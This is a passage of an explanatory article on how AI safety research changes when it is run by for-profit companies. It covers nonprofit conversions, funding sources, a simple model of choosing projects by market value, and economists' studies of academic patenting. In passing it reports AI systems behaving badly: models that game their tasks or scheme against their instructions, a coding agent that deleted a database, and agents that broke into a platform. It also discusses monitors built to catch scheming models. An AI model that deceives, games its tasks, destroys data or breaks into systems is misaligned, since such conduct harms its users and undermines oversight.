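# What commercial spinoffs do to AI safety research

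## How safety research becomes a business, and what could change when it does

AI safety research consists of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and work on testing, understanding, monitoring and securing those systems. The second part includes interpretability, the study of how the processes inside a neural network produce its behavior. Universities, nonprofits and AI developers' own laboratories have all done safety research, but more and more of it happens in companies that must sell something. These companies include former nonprofits, AI developers that build the research into their products, and spinoffs, which sell what a university, nonprofit or laboratory group has developed. Having to sell could change which problems researchers take up and how much of what they learn reaches people outside the company. It could also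 pay for more research without changing either.

Early in 2026 Luthien, a small safety nonprofit, announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its reasons were mostly about speed. Use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, was growing fast, and Luthien wanted to release products while that was happening. Grants were slow compared with the market it hoped to influence, and the US tax authority had still not decided whether donations to Luthien were tax-deductible. Luthien had also joined Seldon, a San Francisco accelerator (a program that gives young companies cash, advice and introductions over a few months), which required a for-profit structure.

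Becoming a business took Luthien little work. It formed a Delaware company and worked out with each earlier funder what to do about existing grants. It had no inventions to transfer, because the founders had assigned theirs to the company when they incorporated it.

The wait for a grant decision depends on the size of the grant and when a group applies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, lists decision times as of November 1. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, takes an average of five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000 and about four weeks for seed grants of up to $200,000. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, promises decisions within three months on its open calls. Some of the faster funding is new, though. BlueDot made nearly all its grants in 2026, and another fund, which aims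 to reply within 21 days, opened only in September. A group in Luthien's position today would have a weaker case for calling grants slow, at least for small sums.

### Five routes to market

The oldest route from research to business is through a patent, which gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time in return for describing it publicly. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged universities to use this route. *University patenting and the quest for technology transfer policy models in Europe* (Martínez and Sterzi, 2019) describes the act's premise as being that universities should own the patents from publicly funded research so that they can license them to industry, possibly to a single firm. In the textbook process, a scientist reports a discovery to the university's technology transfer office. If the office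 decides the discovery is worth protecting, it files for a patent and looks for a firm to license it.

Martínez and Sterzi think the textbook model is too simple. Few university patents are licensed, and few of those earn much. Scientists sometimes bypass the university's technology transfer office, and firms often get involved much earlier than in that model, paying for research and negotiating who will own the results before there are any. BP, for instance, gave $500 million to a Berkeley-led energy consortium in 2007. A sponsor who funds research before the discovery can have more influence over the choice of problem than a licensee who comes afterwards, although a scientist who hopes for a license may have picked the problem with one in mind.

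When a university research project becomes a company, the people behind the idea often leave with it. In a 1996 survey of US universities that Martínez and Sterzi cite, 45% of licensed inventions were only a proof of concept and another 37% were only a laboratory prototype, so a buyer would have had little to work with without the inventor. Universities also encourage spinoffs. Founders at the University of Cambridge, which runs an accelerator for the university's startups, prepares teams for 14 weeks and then presents them to more than 200 investors, partly to compete with companies from MIT and Stanford.

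Conversion, Luthien's route, moves a nonprofit's staff and work into a for-profit company. Researchers often lead it. Apollo Research (2026), a third-party evaluator (an outside organization that tests a developer's models or safeguards), cited growing market demand when it announced the same step in January. Investors can also push for a change. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI in April 2025 conditional on a change of structure, and OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (PBC) that October. OpenAI already ran a capped-profit company, so this was more a restructuring than a conversion, but it gives an idea of how much influence an investor can have.

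An AI developer can turn safety research into a feature of its own product instead of starting a new company. Whether it wants to depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or convenience a developer gives up to make a system safer. A filter that refuses many harmless requests has a high tax. When safety work also improves the product, the tax is negative, and the sales staff will want the feature as much as the safety team does. Security seems to be one such case. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that AI developers were moving into the cybersecurity business and that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defense tools. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

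The last route is acquisition, in which a larger company buys a safety startup, including its staff, code and unpublished work. It usually follows one of the other routes, since there must first be a company to buy. Investors have the most to gain, because a venture fund mostly gets its money back when a company is sold or goes public. After the sale, the buyer decides what the group works on and what it releases.

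Accelerators work on several of these routes at once. Seldon Labs, which runs the program that Luthien joined, advises founders on which problem to pick, how to sell and how to govern the company. When it was raising money for its second batch, a commenter, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, asked what difference the program had made to the first. Esben Kran, a co-founder, listed help in re-incorporating as PBCs, at least $565,000 of investment that would not otherwise have come, and "pivots into more viable business models to support their mission". Kran thought the program had changed the companies' strategic direction less than it had helped them in other ways, because founders of this kind arrive with strong opinions. Kran's account deserves some discount because it came from an organizer during a fundraising round. Still, Seldon Labs itself listed drift away from safety-critical problems among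 the most likely ways to fail.

### The money on offer

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown quickly. The figures for the thirteen funders in Manifund's table add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and two funders have no figure for 2025, which exaggerates the growth. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, with $1 billion (up from $409 million) for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes next with an estimated $250 million, though by November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is listed at $200 million.

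Venture funding figures are available only for individual programs. Seldon's second batch offered investments of up to $500,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, and the companies in its first batch had raised more than $10 million in total. Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and invests, puts up to $5 million into a company and sometimes much more. Manifund reports that, by Halcyon's own count, it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, with $500 million in follow-on funding. These sums are small compared with the philanthropic total, but they do not include what a successful company could raise later, which is a large part of the attraction.

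The two kinds of money are also becoming harder to tell apart. Coefficient Giving now buys shares in for-profit safety companies, and expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The equity goes straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy work might affect, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). In September, Coefficient also opened *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders aimed at "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Its funding stages have names borrowed from venture capital, and range from a "pre-seed" of $200,000 to "scale" money of $200 million or more. PBCs can still get some grants. BlueDot funds for-profits in some cases, and a $5 million fund from the data company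 Mercor is explicitly open to PBCs.

Nonprofits that rely on grants are also tied to the AI business. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) infers that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares, and Anthropic did so in November. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. No one knows how much of that will go to safety research.

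In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading developers lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft shared an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, are heavily exposed to AI. So a group that stays on grants doesn't have to please customers, but a crash in AI shares could hurt it about as badly as it would hurt a startup.

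### Direction and openness

Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs a venture fund for safety companies. It has invested in a firm that certifies where an AI computation physically takes place, one that develops insurance standards for AI agents, and one that protects small businesses from cyberattack. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety will never reach the necessary scale through philanthropy and regulation alone, and points to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow. Ralston also concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. Someone who worries about commercialization could accept both statements. The disagreement is over whether companies add work on problems that customers will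 pay to solve or draw researchers away from other problems.

The direction of a group's research is which problems it works on, as distinct from how much it produces. It is usually measured by sorting the group's papers by topic and tracking each topic's share over the years. When there are few papers, job advertisements and staff lists can help.

Openness is a separate matter and needs several measures: the share of its results that a group publishes, the delay between finishing a piece of work and releasing it, and whether outsiders can get the data and tools and are allowed to use them. The share is the hardest to measure, because outsiders can count published papers but not unpublished results. The share can also fall while the number of papers rises. If a group publishes all ten of its projects one year, takes investment, and later publishes 15 out of 30, its share has halved, but other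 researchers have five more papers to read. This helps anyone who wants to build on the work, but hurts anyone who relies on the group for a full picture of what it found.

A change in research direction and a change in openness can also be mistaken for each other. Imagine a group that runs five interpretability projects and five monitoring projects, and publishes a paper on each. It becomes a company that sells monitoring and keeps the same ten projects, but now publishes only four of the interpretability papers and one of the monitoring papers. Interpretability's share of its published papers rises from 50% to 80%. A reader who sorted the papers by topic would conclude that the company had turned towards basic research, when it had only started publishing less of its work.

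### The missing comparison

Even good measures of research output can't show how much of a change incorporation caused, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the same group would have published that year without incorporating. For example, a nonprofit might publish twelve papers one year, incorporate, and publish six the next. Incorporation reduced its output by six papers only if it would otherwise have published twelve again. If the staff had already decided to spend their time on engineering and would have published seven papers as a nonprofit, incorporation reduced output by one. If the last grant was running out and the group would have closed, incorporation increased output by six.

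Comparing companies with groups that stayed nonprofit does not by itself show what commercializing changed, because of a selection effect in which the groups that commercialize may have been different from the start. Luthien already wanted to ship products before it converted, and gave that as a reason for converting. If it now produces more software and fewer papers than a nonprofit of its size, part of that difference will predate the conversion. Kran's remark about strong-minded founders also suggests a selection effect. Investors add to it, since a fund like Ralston's looks for companies with something to sell.

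Economists who study universities can reduce the problem by following the same scientists before and after a patent, matching them with similar scientists who never filed one, or studying a change in the law that the scientists did not choose. The last method can still mislead. When several European countries abolished the "professor's privilege", a rule that let academics own their inventions, universities patented more. Martínez and Sterzi conclude that much of this increase seems to have been a shift of ownership from firms and individuals to public institutions. Counting only university-owned patents would therefore overstate any growth in academic invention.

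There is much less material on AI safety. Luthien and Apollo Research both announced their conversions in 2026, so a before-and-after comparison can cover less than a year after the change.

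## How paying customers change which problems are chosen

Because there is so little evidence on how customers change the direction of research, the debate has mostly been about incentives. People on both sides call those incentives aligned or distorted, usually without asking how much. The small model below illustrates the question with numbers made up for this reference, and nobody has measured the actual quantities.

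### One project out of twenty

Suppose a group can take on one project and has 20 candidates. Each candidate has a safety value (how much it would reduce the risks from AI) and a market value (how much customers would pay for it). Both values are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero and about two-thirds of its values within one unit of zero. If the correlation between them, r, is 1, the project that sells best is also the best for safety, and if r is 0, market value doesn't help predict safety value.

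A group that picks the candidate with the highest safety value gets a safety value of 1.87 on average, the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If a group picks by market value instead, the market value of its project also averages 1.87. Each unit of market value brings r units of safety value on average, so the project's expected safety value is 1.87r, or 0.56 when r is 0.3.

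Few founders of safety companies would admit to choosing that way. If a founder instead adds the two values and picks the project with the highest total, that project's expected safety value is 1.87 × √((1 + r)/2), or 1.51 at r = 0.3. The square root is the correlation between a project's safety value and its total, because their covariance is 1 + r and the total has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2r).

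| Correlation r | Chosen by safety value | Chosen by equal mix | Chosen by market value | Market-led projects needed to match one safety-led project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.87 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.87 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.1 |

A purely market-led sector therefore needs 1/r times as many projects to break even with a safety-led one. At r = 0.3 that is 3.3 times as many, which investors could afford. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups*, put venture capital in AI at about $190 billion for 2025. If projects cost the same either way, about 3% of that would fund 3.3 times as much work as the $1.85 billion of philanthropy expected for 2026. But if r is zero, the projects are worth nothing on average however many are funded, and if r is negative, funding more of them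 does more harm.

A founder who gives safety value and market value equal weight loses fairly little, keeping 81% of the safety value at r = 0.3 and 71% even at r = 0. But the weight on safety may slip over time. If market value comes to count four times as much as safety value, the expected result at r = 0.3 falls from 1.51 to 0.93.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the average project is worth nothing. If it does one unit of good, a market-led choice at r = 0.3 yields 1.56 against 2.87, and breaking even takes only 1.8 times as many projects. Money then helps even when r is zero. If the average project does half a unit of harm, the market-led choice yields 0.06 against 1.37, and breaking even takes about 23 times as many projects.

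The second assumption is that the projects' values add up. Two companies that sell nearly the same monitor don't do twice as much good as one, so more projects are then a poor substitute for choosing projects for safety. But if only the best project counts, as with a breakthrough that everyone can copy, 20 projects picked at random will match one safety-led project even at r = 0, because the best of the 20 is worth 1.87 on average. Venture investors think about portfolios in roughly this way, but it works for safety only if the other 19 projects do no damage.

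The model also overstates the safety-led group's advantage by assuming it can judge safety value perfectly, while a real grantmaker has to guess. If the grantmaker's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with true safety value, the chosen project is worth 1.12, and a market with r = 0.3 needs only twice as many projects to match that. If the grantmaker's correlation is lower than r, customers would choose better.

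Most published disagreement is about one of these inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that r is high for certain kinds of work. Mawby and Landes argue that grant-funded research follows safety value less closely than its supporters think. Critics tend to say that the average product does harm, or that a founder's concern for safety won't last once investors are involved.

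### Hobbhahn's conditions

Hobbhahn uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An "AGI safety product" has to make such systems meaningfully safer and turn a profit. Hobbhahn's candidates are tools for model testing, agent monitoring and control, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and computer security.

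The first condition is that the market must reward work close enough to what reduces extreme risks. Otherwise, Hobbhahn writes, such products are "an actively bad idea", because they pull a group towards less useful work. Hobbhahn thinks the gap has narrowed since late 2024, when researchers began to see early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that knowingly game their tasks or scheme against their instructions. Ordinary customers now encounter some of these failures. Hobbhahn's example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a database.

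What a company learns from today's systems must also apply to later ones. Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from a version of current methods, in which transformers (the standard neural network design for language models) go through large-scale pre-training and then reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. Testing tools would then need only modest changes. Agents would probably keep using code and other readable interfaces for some time even if their written reasoning became unintelligible, so a monitor would still have something to read. Much of computer security doesn't depend on a model's architecture. Hobbhahn calls this assumption about AGI "very load-bearing" and says that people who reject it should reject the whole idea.

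Work on common failures may also help with rare and severe ones. Many companies will pay to stop a model from leaking private data or being jailbroken (prompted in a way that gets around its safeguards), but far fewer will pay to check whether a model inside an AI developer is scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that in many ways these problems don't overlap, but sees two kinds of exception. Sometimes both problems lack the same method, so a good interpretability technique or a well-calibrated monitor would work on both. In other cases, the solution to the common problem also helps with the severe one. For instance, access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrict a misaligned model.

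Theoretical work doesn't suit a for-profit company. Hobbhahn gives agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and theoretical bounds as examples, and says the research nonprofits MIRI and ARC should probably not be for-profit. Most AI governance work is also unsuitable because it is hard to make into a product, and so is research that could earn a little money but will never grow enough to interest investors. Hobbhahn thinks market feedback is actively harmful in these areas because it forces a group to switch to something with a clearer business case.

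The conditions are sensible, but the correlation weakens with each one. Suppose market value has a correlation of 0.7 with progress on common failures, which has a correlation of 0.7 with progress on severe ones, which has a correlation of 0.7 with progress on severe failures in later systems. If nothing else connects market value to that last kind of progress, r is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. So someone who finds every step of Hobbhahn's argument fairly convincing could still conclude that it takes about three market-led projects to replace one chosen for safety. Security is the strongest candidate for a higher figure because it involves fewer steps, since the same access control works against a thief today and a misaligned model later.

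Hobbhahn also argues that automated safety research will need a lot of computing power, and expected that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027. Investors can usually supply such sums faster than philanthropists, which is a reason to expect more projects but has no bearing on r.

Hobbhahn had a stake in the conclusion. Hobbhahn published the essay alongside Apollo Research's conversion, and Hobbhahn's favorite example, safety monitoring, is what Apollo Research sells. The essay lists motivated reasoning among the main dangers and acknowledges that nobody has yet verified the case for monitoring in practice.

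### Do monitors mostly help to sell AI?

A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay who was considering building monitors worried that a "safety monitor" might in practice make AI reliable enough for commercial use, and asked whether people would deploy less AI without it. The commenter suggested asking whether the capabilities team of an AI developer with no special concern for safety would build the same product.

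Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors will plausibly make consumer applications more capable. But a small company's monitors are unlikely to advance the frontier when hundreds of people at the AI developers work on that full-time, and Hobbhahn saw very little harm in other programmers working faster. The commenter replied that monitors could still advance the frontier indirectly, because if they make AI more useful commercially, developing the underlying models becomes more profitable.

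Hobbhahn's answer works for one company but less well for the industry that the same essay predicts. The essay predicts billion-dollar safety companies and a market that might resemble IT security, which Hobbhahn puts at 5–10% of the IT market. An industry of that size would exist largely because its products made customers more comfortable using AI, and it would surely raise the demand for models.

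Whether that is bad depends on what the customers would have done otherwise. A monitor reduces risk if they would have deployed the same agents without it, but may add risk if they would have waited. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from earlier technological disasters, points out that seatbelts and other safety features can lead operators to take more risks, and that better performance is easily confused with better safety. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* explores a similar worry about competing AI developers, starting from a breakthrough that makes many but not all systems cheap to align.

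The first case looks more common for coding agents. Luthien converted because the use of these agents was already growing fast, which suggests that plenty of customers don't wait for a monitor before using them, though a hospital or a bank might. In the model, a product that mainly unlocks new and risky uses has a negative safety value however well it sells, and a sector full of such products would be the one that needs 23 projects to replace one.

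The same commenter thought that monitors might also turn up reproducible examples of misalignment in realistic work, which many research projects lack. But the examples may contain a customer's proprietary code.

### Grants distort choices too

Mawby and Landes argue that a research direction can survive for years because it persuades grantmakers and fellow researchers, even if nobody who might use the work wants it. They say researchers also chase prestigious conference papers, try to please funders and build empires. "Revenue is a reality check", they write, because if a product doesn't sell, customers either haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price or don't want it. They concede that many safety startups will drift into capabilities work or neighboring markets, but argue that drift is often good when the original mission was poor. They also prefer the way companies fail,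 since a bankruptcy is easier to notice than an unread paper.

Paying customers are attractive partly because they provide faster feedback. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* says nonprofits go 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds, while a company can learn from its sales within days or even seconds. But Manifund doesn't treat revenue as proof of value. It thinks research for publication is a clearer fit for nonprofits, and that a watchdog over AI developers probably shouldn't take their money.

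Kat Woods argues in *Should you start a for profit AI safety org* that nonprofits distort a founder's incentives "slightly", since most of their funders also want to improve the world, while for-profits do so "massively", since customers want their own lives to get better right away. Woods adds that going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter. Dave Orr, who has long experience of nonprofit boards and funders, replied that quick feedback can matter as much as incentives or more. Orr thought that the most common result for a new nonprofit is to make no difference to its problem, and that an excellent test for dangerous autonomy achieves nothing if no AI developer adopts it. The reply to Orr was that customers can tell a company whether it has helped with their immediate problems, but not whether it has helped with AI safety.

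Suppose fast feedback lets a company try 200 ideas in the time a nonprofit takes to consider 20. In the model, the best seller of 200 ideas is 2.75 units above average in commercial value, so at r = 0.3 its expected safety value is 0.82. That is more than the 0.56 expected from the best seller of 20, but less than half of what a safety-led group with perfect judgement gets from 20.

Orr is right about tools that do no good until someone adopts them, because a sale is evidence of adoption. Sales are much weaker evidence that a tool prevents rare disasters. A customer whose agents have never turned against the company can't tell whether its monitor would have caught one that did. For the same reason, Mawby and Landes make too much of visible failure. When a safety company goes bankrupt, everyone learns that customers wouldn't pay, but not whether the idea was valuable.

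Mawby, Landes and Orr all base their arguments about grantmakers' judgement on experience and examples. None of them counts how often grant-funded safety research goes wrong, so how much of it does is still unknown. Mawby is also building a safety company and so has a stake in the answer.

The break-even number matters only when a company takes people away from safety-led work. If it hires engineers who would otherwise have built advertising software, any r above zero is a gain. Eric Ho makes this case in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), arguing that companies can attract different talent as well as different money. Mawby and Landes assume something similar when they defend trade secrets on the grounds that hidden research is better than none, provided that companies add people to the field and don't just move them. Hobbhahn's essay casts some doubt on that, since he writes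 that the people who understand AGI safety best are mostly at nonprofits and AI developers already, so at least the founders and early researchers will often come from there.

The lack of other funding has become a weaker argument for commercial safety work since 2023. When Hobbhahn warned about profit incentives in a comment on Ho's post, someone replied that work free of those incentives is better only if another source of funding exists, and that mostly it didn't. Philanthropic funding is now much larger, but it can still vanish suddenly. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) cites the 2022 collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which had given about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months.

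### Safety that pays for itself

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, makes the more optimistic argument that some techniques make a system more capable because they make it more aligned. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer and which all the leading developers adopted. In the best case, researchers would find a technique that removed the danger and was so useful that every competitor needed it. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay extends this to companies, arguing that if alignment makes AI worth more, alignment companies will grow, train people and attract capital, and this will change what the rest of the industry rewards.

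The essay also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some probability of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. As one commenter noted, the statements are extreme, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" rules out any overlap.

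Another comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that alignment work might make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI, a distinction the essay had blurred. The essay's defenders agreed and narrowed their claim to techniques that inherently improve both safety and usefulness, so that even a selfish developer would switch to them. This narrower claim is reasonable, and it explains how a safety technique can spread without goodwill. The essay itself calls the idea fairly speculative.

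However, examples of such techniques are weak evidence about r, and so is Hobbhahn's list. If r is zero, five out of 20 projects are still above average on both safety and market value. At r = 0.3 the figure is about six, and at r = −0.3 it is about four. So anyone can draw up a respectable list of profitable safety products whether the market is a good guide, a useless one or a slightly harmful one.

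Profitable safety work is also the work that someone else is most likely to do. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, makes the related point that if scores on a safety benchmark rise closely with general capabilities, more capable models will probably improve on it anyway. Hobbhahn replies that someone often has to create a market, and that a company interested only in profit would lack the expertise to prepare for risks that haven't appeared yet. Mawby and Landes give the example of Stripe, a payments company founded in 2010 even though online payments had existed since the 1990s. They add that arriving even six months sooner could matter.

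Both replies have some force, but they justify less credit than founders might like. A company that releases a product six months before others would have should count only six months of its benefit. In monitoring, other companies were already at work. Ho wrote in 2023 that quite a few startups had raised about $50 million to $100 million each to monitor machine-learning models and were adapting their products to language models. Ho also expected customers to monitor mostly for mundane problems. A safety-minded founder adds only the monitoring for rare and severe failures, which customers have the least reason to pay for.

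They may have more reason later, since r isn't fixed. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies invest in safety when lawsuits, fines and scandals make neglecting it expensive. Character.AI, for example, announced new safety features only after families had sued over the deaths of teenagers. Stricter liability would raise the market value of safety work. But liability works best for harms that have already happened and that a court can trace to a company, while Hobbhahn's extreme risks must be prevented before there is anything to sue over.

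### Founders who pivot

Hobbhahn describes how a company might get "pulled sideways". It might sell safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that they pay more for capability tests and training environments. It might build safety monitors, find that they also work well for analyzing capabilities, and move its staff to that work. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and start making different products for ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think that the lessons will transfer. At each step the company has an excuse that might even be true, such as that the extra revenue will pay for more safety research.

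One commenter on the essay argued that the way to succeed is to pivot. Many successful startups change direction at least once, and founders who look for the perfect safety product from the start may never find a customer. In the commenter's view, it would be better to build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more capital and a large team. At r = 0.3, a safety-led group that does one project a year produces 3.73 in two years. A company that spends its first year on the best-selling project produces 0.56 that year. To catch up, it needs to do just over two projects in its second year, chosen by the equal mix. If half of such companies fail before then, the survivors need to do about four. Growth like that is quite possible for a startup with venture funding.

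The weak point is the return to safety work. If by the second year the company gives market value four times the weight of safety, it needs more than three projects to catch up, or nearly seven if half of the companies fail. In the comment on Ho's post, Hobbhahn explained that the weights would shift because some investors only came for the product and some employees only want to ship things. These same people would then have to approve the return to safety.

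Investors can influence which problems a company chooses even before it has customers, because the founder has to appeal to them first. They can also take risks that a founder can't, since a fund with 30 companies does well if one becomes enormous, and loses only its stake in one that does harm. The usual answer is to choose investors who share the mission, and Hobbhahn advised working only with funders who fully understand it. A company raising a first round of a few million dollars may well be able to do that, but later rounds are larger, and a company that depends on them will have less freedom to turn investors away.

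Hobbhahn also suggests a way to delay the choice. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become equity if the research led to a viable safety product or a donation if it didn't. A few programs, including the Seldon accelerator, already come close to this. The founders would still have a strong incentive to decide that they had found a product, but they would decide before they had customers to keep or staff hired to serve them.

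## What patents and startups did to the topics university scientists study

University scientists who patent their work or start companies far outnumber safety companies, and economists can compare what the scientists published before and after doing so. Most of these studies count papers, but a few also track topics. Scientists who commercialize while keeping their university posts generally publish more than before and move slightly towards questions that interest companies. There is less research on scientists who leave for a company, and it mostly shows that they publish less.

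Early evidence on how scientists chose topics came from surveys. In one from 1986, 30% of life scientists with industry funding said they had considered commercial potential when choosing projects, compared with 7% of those without. This doesn't show that the funding changed what they studied, because companies may have funded scientists who already liked commercial questions.

### Life scientists who patent

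Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006), in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction*, tried to separate the two. They followed 3,862 American life scientists from the PhD until 1999, or until they left academia. The scientists were drawn at random from the disciplines in which biotechnology firms find their advisers. Only 473 (12%) ever patented anything, usually once or twice.

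The patenters published more at every stage of their careers. Ten years after the PhD, for example, they averaged 2.5 papers a year and the others 1.8. But they had also been unusually productive just before they patented. A scientist whose output in the previous year was one standard deviation higher was about 20% more likely to file a first patent. Their topics had often changed by then too, since scientists whose latest papers resembled those of existing patenters were about 40% more likely to file. A patent may therefore be a sign that a project is already going well and has commercial uses. If so, anyone who simply compared scientists' work before and after a patent would mistake both for effects of the patent.

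Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this by using inverse probability of treatment weighting, a method from biostatistics, with patenting as the "treatment". They weighted each scientist by one divided by the probability that someone with the same record would have made the same choice, so scientists who made an unlikely choice count for more.

Here is an invented example with eight scientists, four of whom have just had a good year and four a quiet one.

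| Previous year | Choice | Scientists | Papers each, next year | Probability of the choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Patent | 3 | 6 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Good | No patent | 1 | 5 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Quiet | Patent | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Quiet | No patent | 3 | 2 | 3/4 | 1.33 |

Among scientists whose previous years were similar, those who patent publish one more paper than those who don't. Without weights, the gap is 2.5 papers, because the four patenters average 5.25 and the four others 2.75. It is larger mainly because three of the patenters had just had a good year. With the weights, each row counts as four scientists, and the patenters average 4.5 papers and the others 3.5, a gap of one.

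Careers last many years, so the method multiplies the yearly probabilities together. If a scientist had a 90% chance of not patenting in one year and did not patent, then had a 20% chance of patenting the next year and did, the combined probability is 0.18 and the weight is 1/0.18, or about 5.6. Such weights can become huge, so the economists replaced the 1 in the numerator with a second probability, from a model that ignores the scientist's recent record.

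An earlier patent may have raised a scientist's recent output, for instance by bringing in money for the laboratory. Comparing only scientists with equal recent output would then hide part of the patent's effect.

The weights can't correct for anything missing from the data. Suppose the patenters in the table were better at spotting promising problems, and that this talent explained their extra paper. Weighting would still give a gap of one paper, even though patenting had no effect.

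With the weights, scientists published about 27% more papers a year once they had started patenting. Without the weights, the increase was 48%, so nearly half of the apparent benefit came from which scientists patented and when. Comparing each scientist with their own past gave an increase of 22%. The economists expected the weighted estimate to be too high, because the weights couldn't adjust for talent that the data didn't capture. They expected the comparison with the past to be too low, because patenters had been unusually productive just before they filed. If they were right about both, the true effect lies between 22% and 27%.

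The extra papers don't seem to have been worse. Patenters were about as likely as before to appear first or last in the author list, where life scientists put the main contributors. The average impact factor of the journals they published in, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, rose by about 5%, which could be chance. The published version, *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (2009), describes this as a "weak positive effect" on quality.

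### How commercial is a paper?

Topics are harder to measure than output. Azoulay and colleagues began with the words in papers' titles, and gave a word a high weight if patenters used it much more than other scientists did. One of their examples is "ubiquitin", the name of a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. By 1999, Keith Wilkinson, a biochemist with a patent, had used 330 words in his titles, and 24 of them were "ubiquitin", a share of 0.073. Adding the shares of the eight other patenters who had used the word gives 0.145. Scientists without patents had used it 30 times, so its weight is 0.145 divided by 30, or about 0.005. "HIV-inhibitory" has more than twice that weight because only one title by a non-patenter contained it.

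A scientist's score for a year is the average weight of the words in the titles of their papers that year. The weights come from the previous year's papers, excluding the scientist's own. If the score rises from one year to the next, the scientist must have changed vocabulary, since a change in what everyone else wrote about that year wouldn't affect it.

Starting to patent raised this score by 8.8%. The economists also rated each journal by the share of its authors who worked for companies, which was 1.6% for the *Journal of General Physiology*, for example, and 35.7% for the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. The average rating of the journals where patenters published rose by 4.2%, or from 7.6% to 7.9% for a typical scientist. The share of papers written with someone from a company rose by 29%. For a scientist at the sample average of 7.5%, that share would reach about 9.7%, or about two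 more papers in every hundred.

The increase in company coauthors is the largest of the three changes, but it is the weakest evidence about topics because a scientist can work with a company on the same problem as before. The title words and the journals are better evidence, and they changed by less than 10%. Even these changes might not all be due to patenting. For the number of papers, the economists also compared scientists with their own past and tested how large unmeasured differences in talent would have to be to overturn the result, but they reported neither check for topics. They wrote that patenters "may be shifting their research focus".

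A shift like this can happen even if scientists aren't motivated by money. A patent makes a scientist visible to companies, whose researchers may raise interesting questions the scientist hadn't come across. Or the scientist may start choosing some projects partly for their commercial reward. The economists couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and took no position on whether the new topics were better or worse.

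The study bears on how much weight scientists give to market value in the project-choice model, but not on r, the correlation between a project's market value and how worthwhile it is.

### More basic papers but a smaller share

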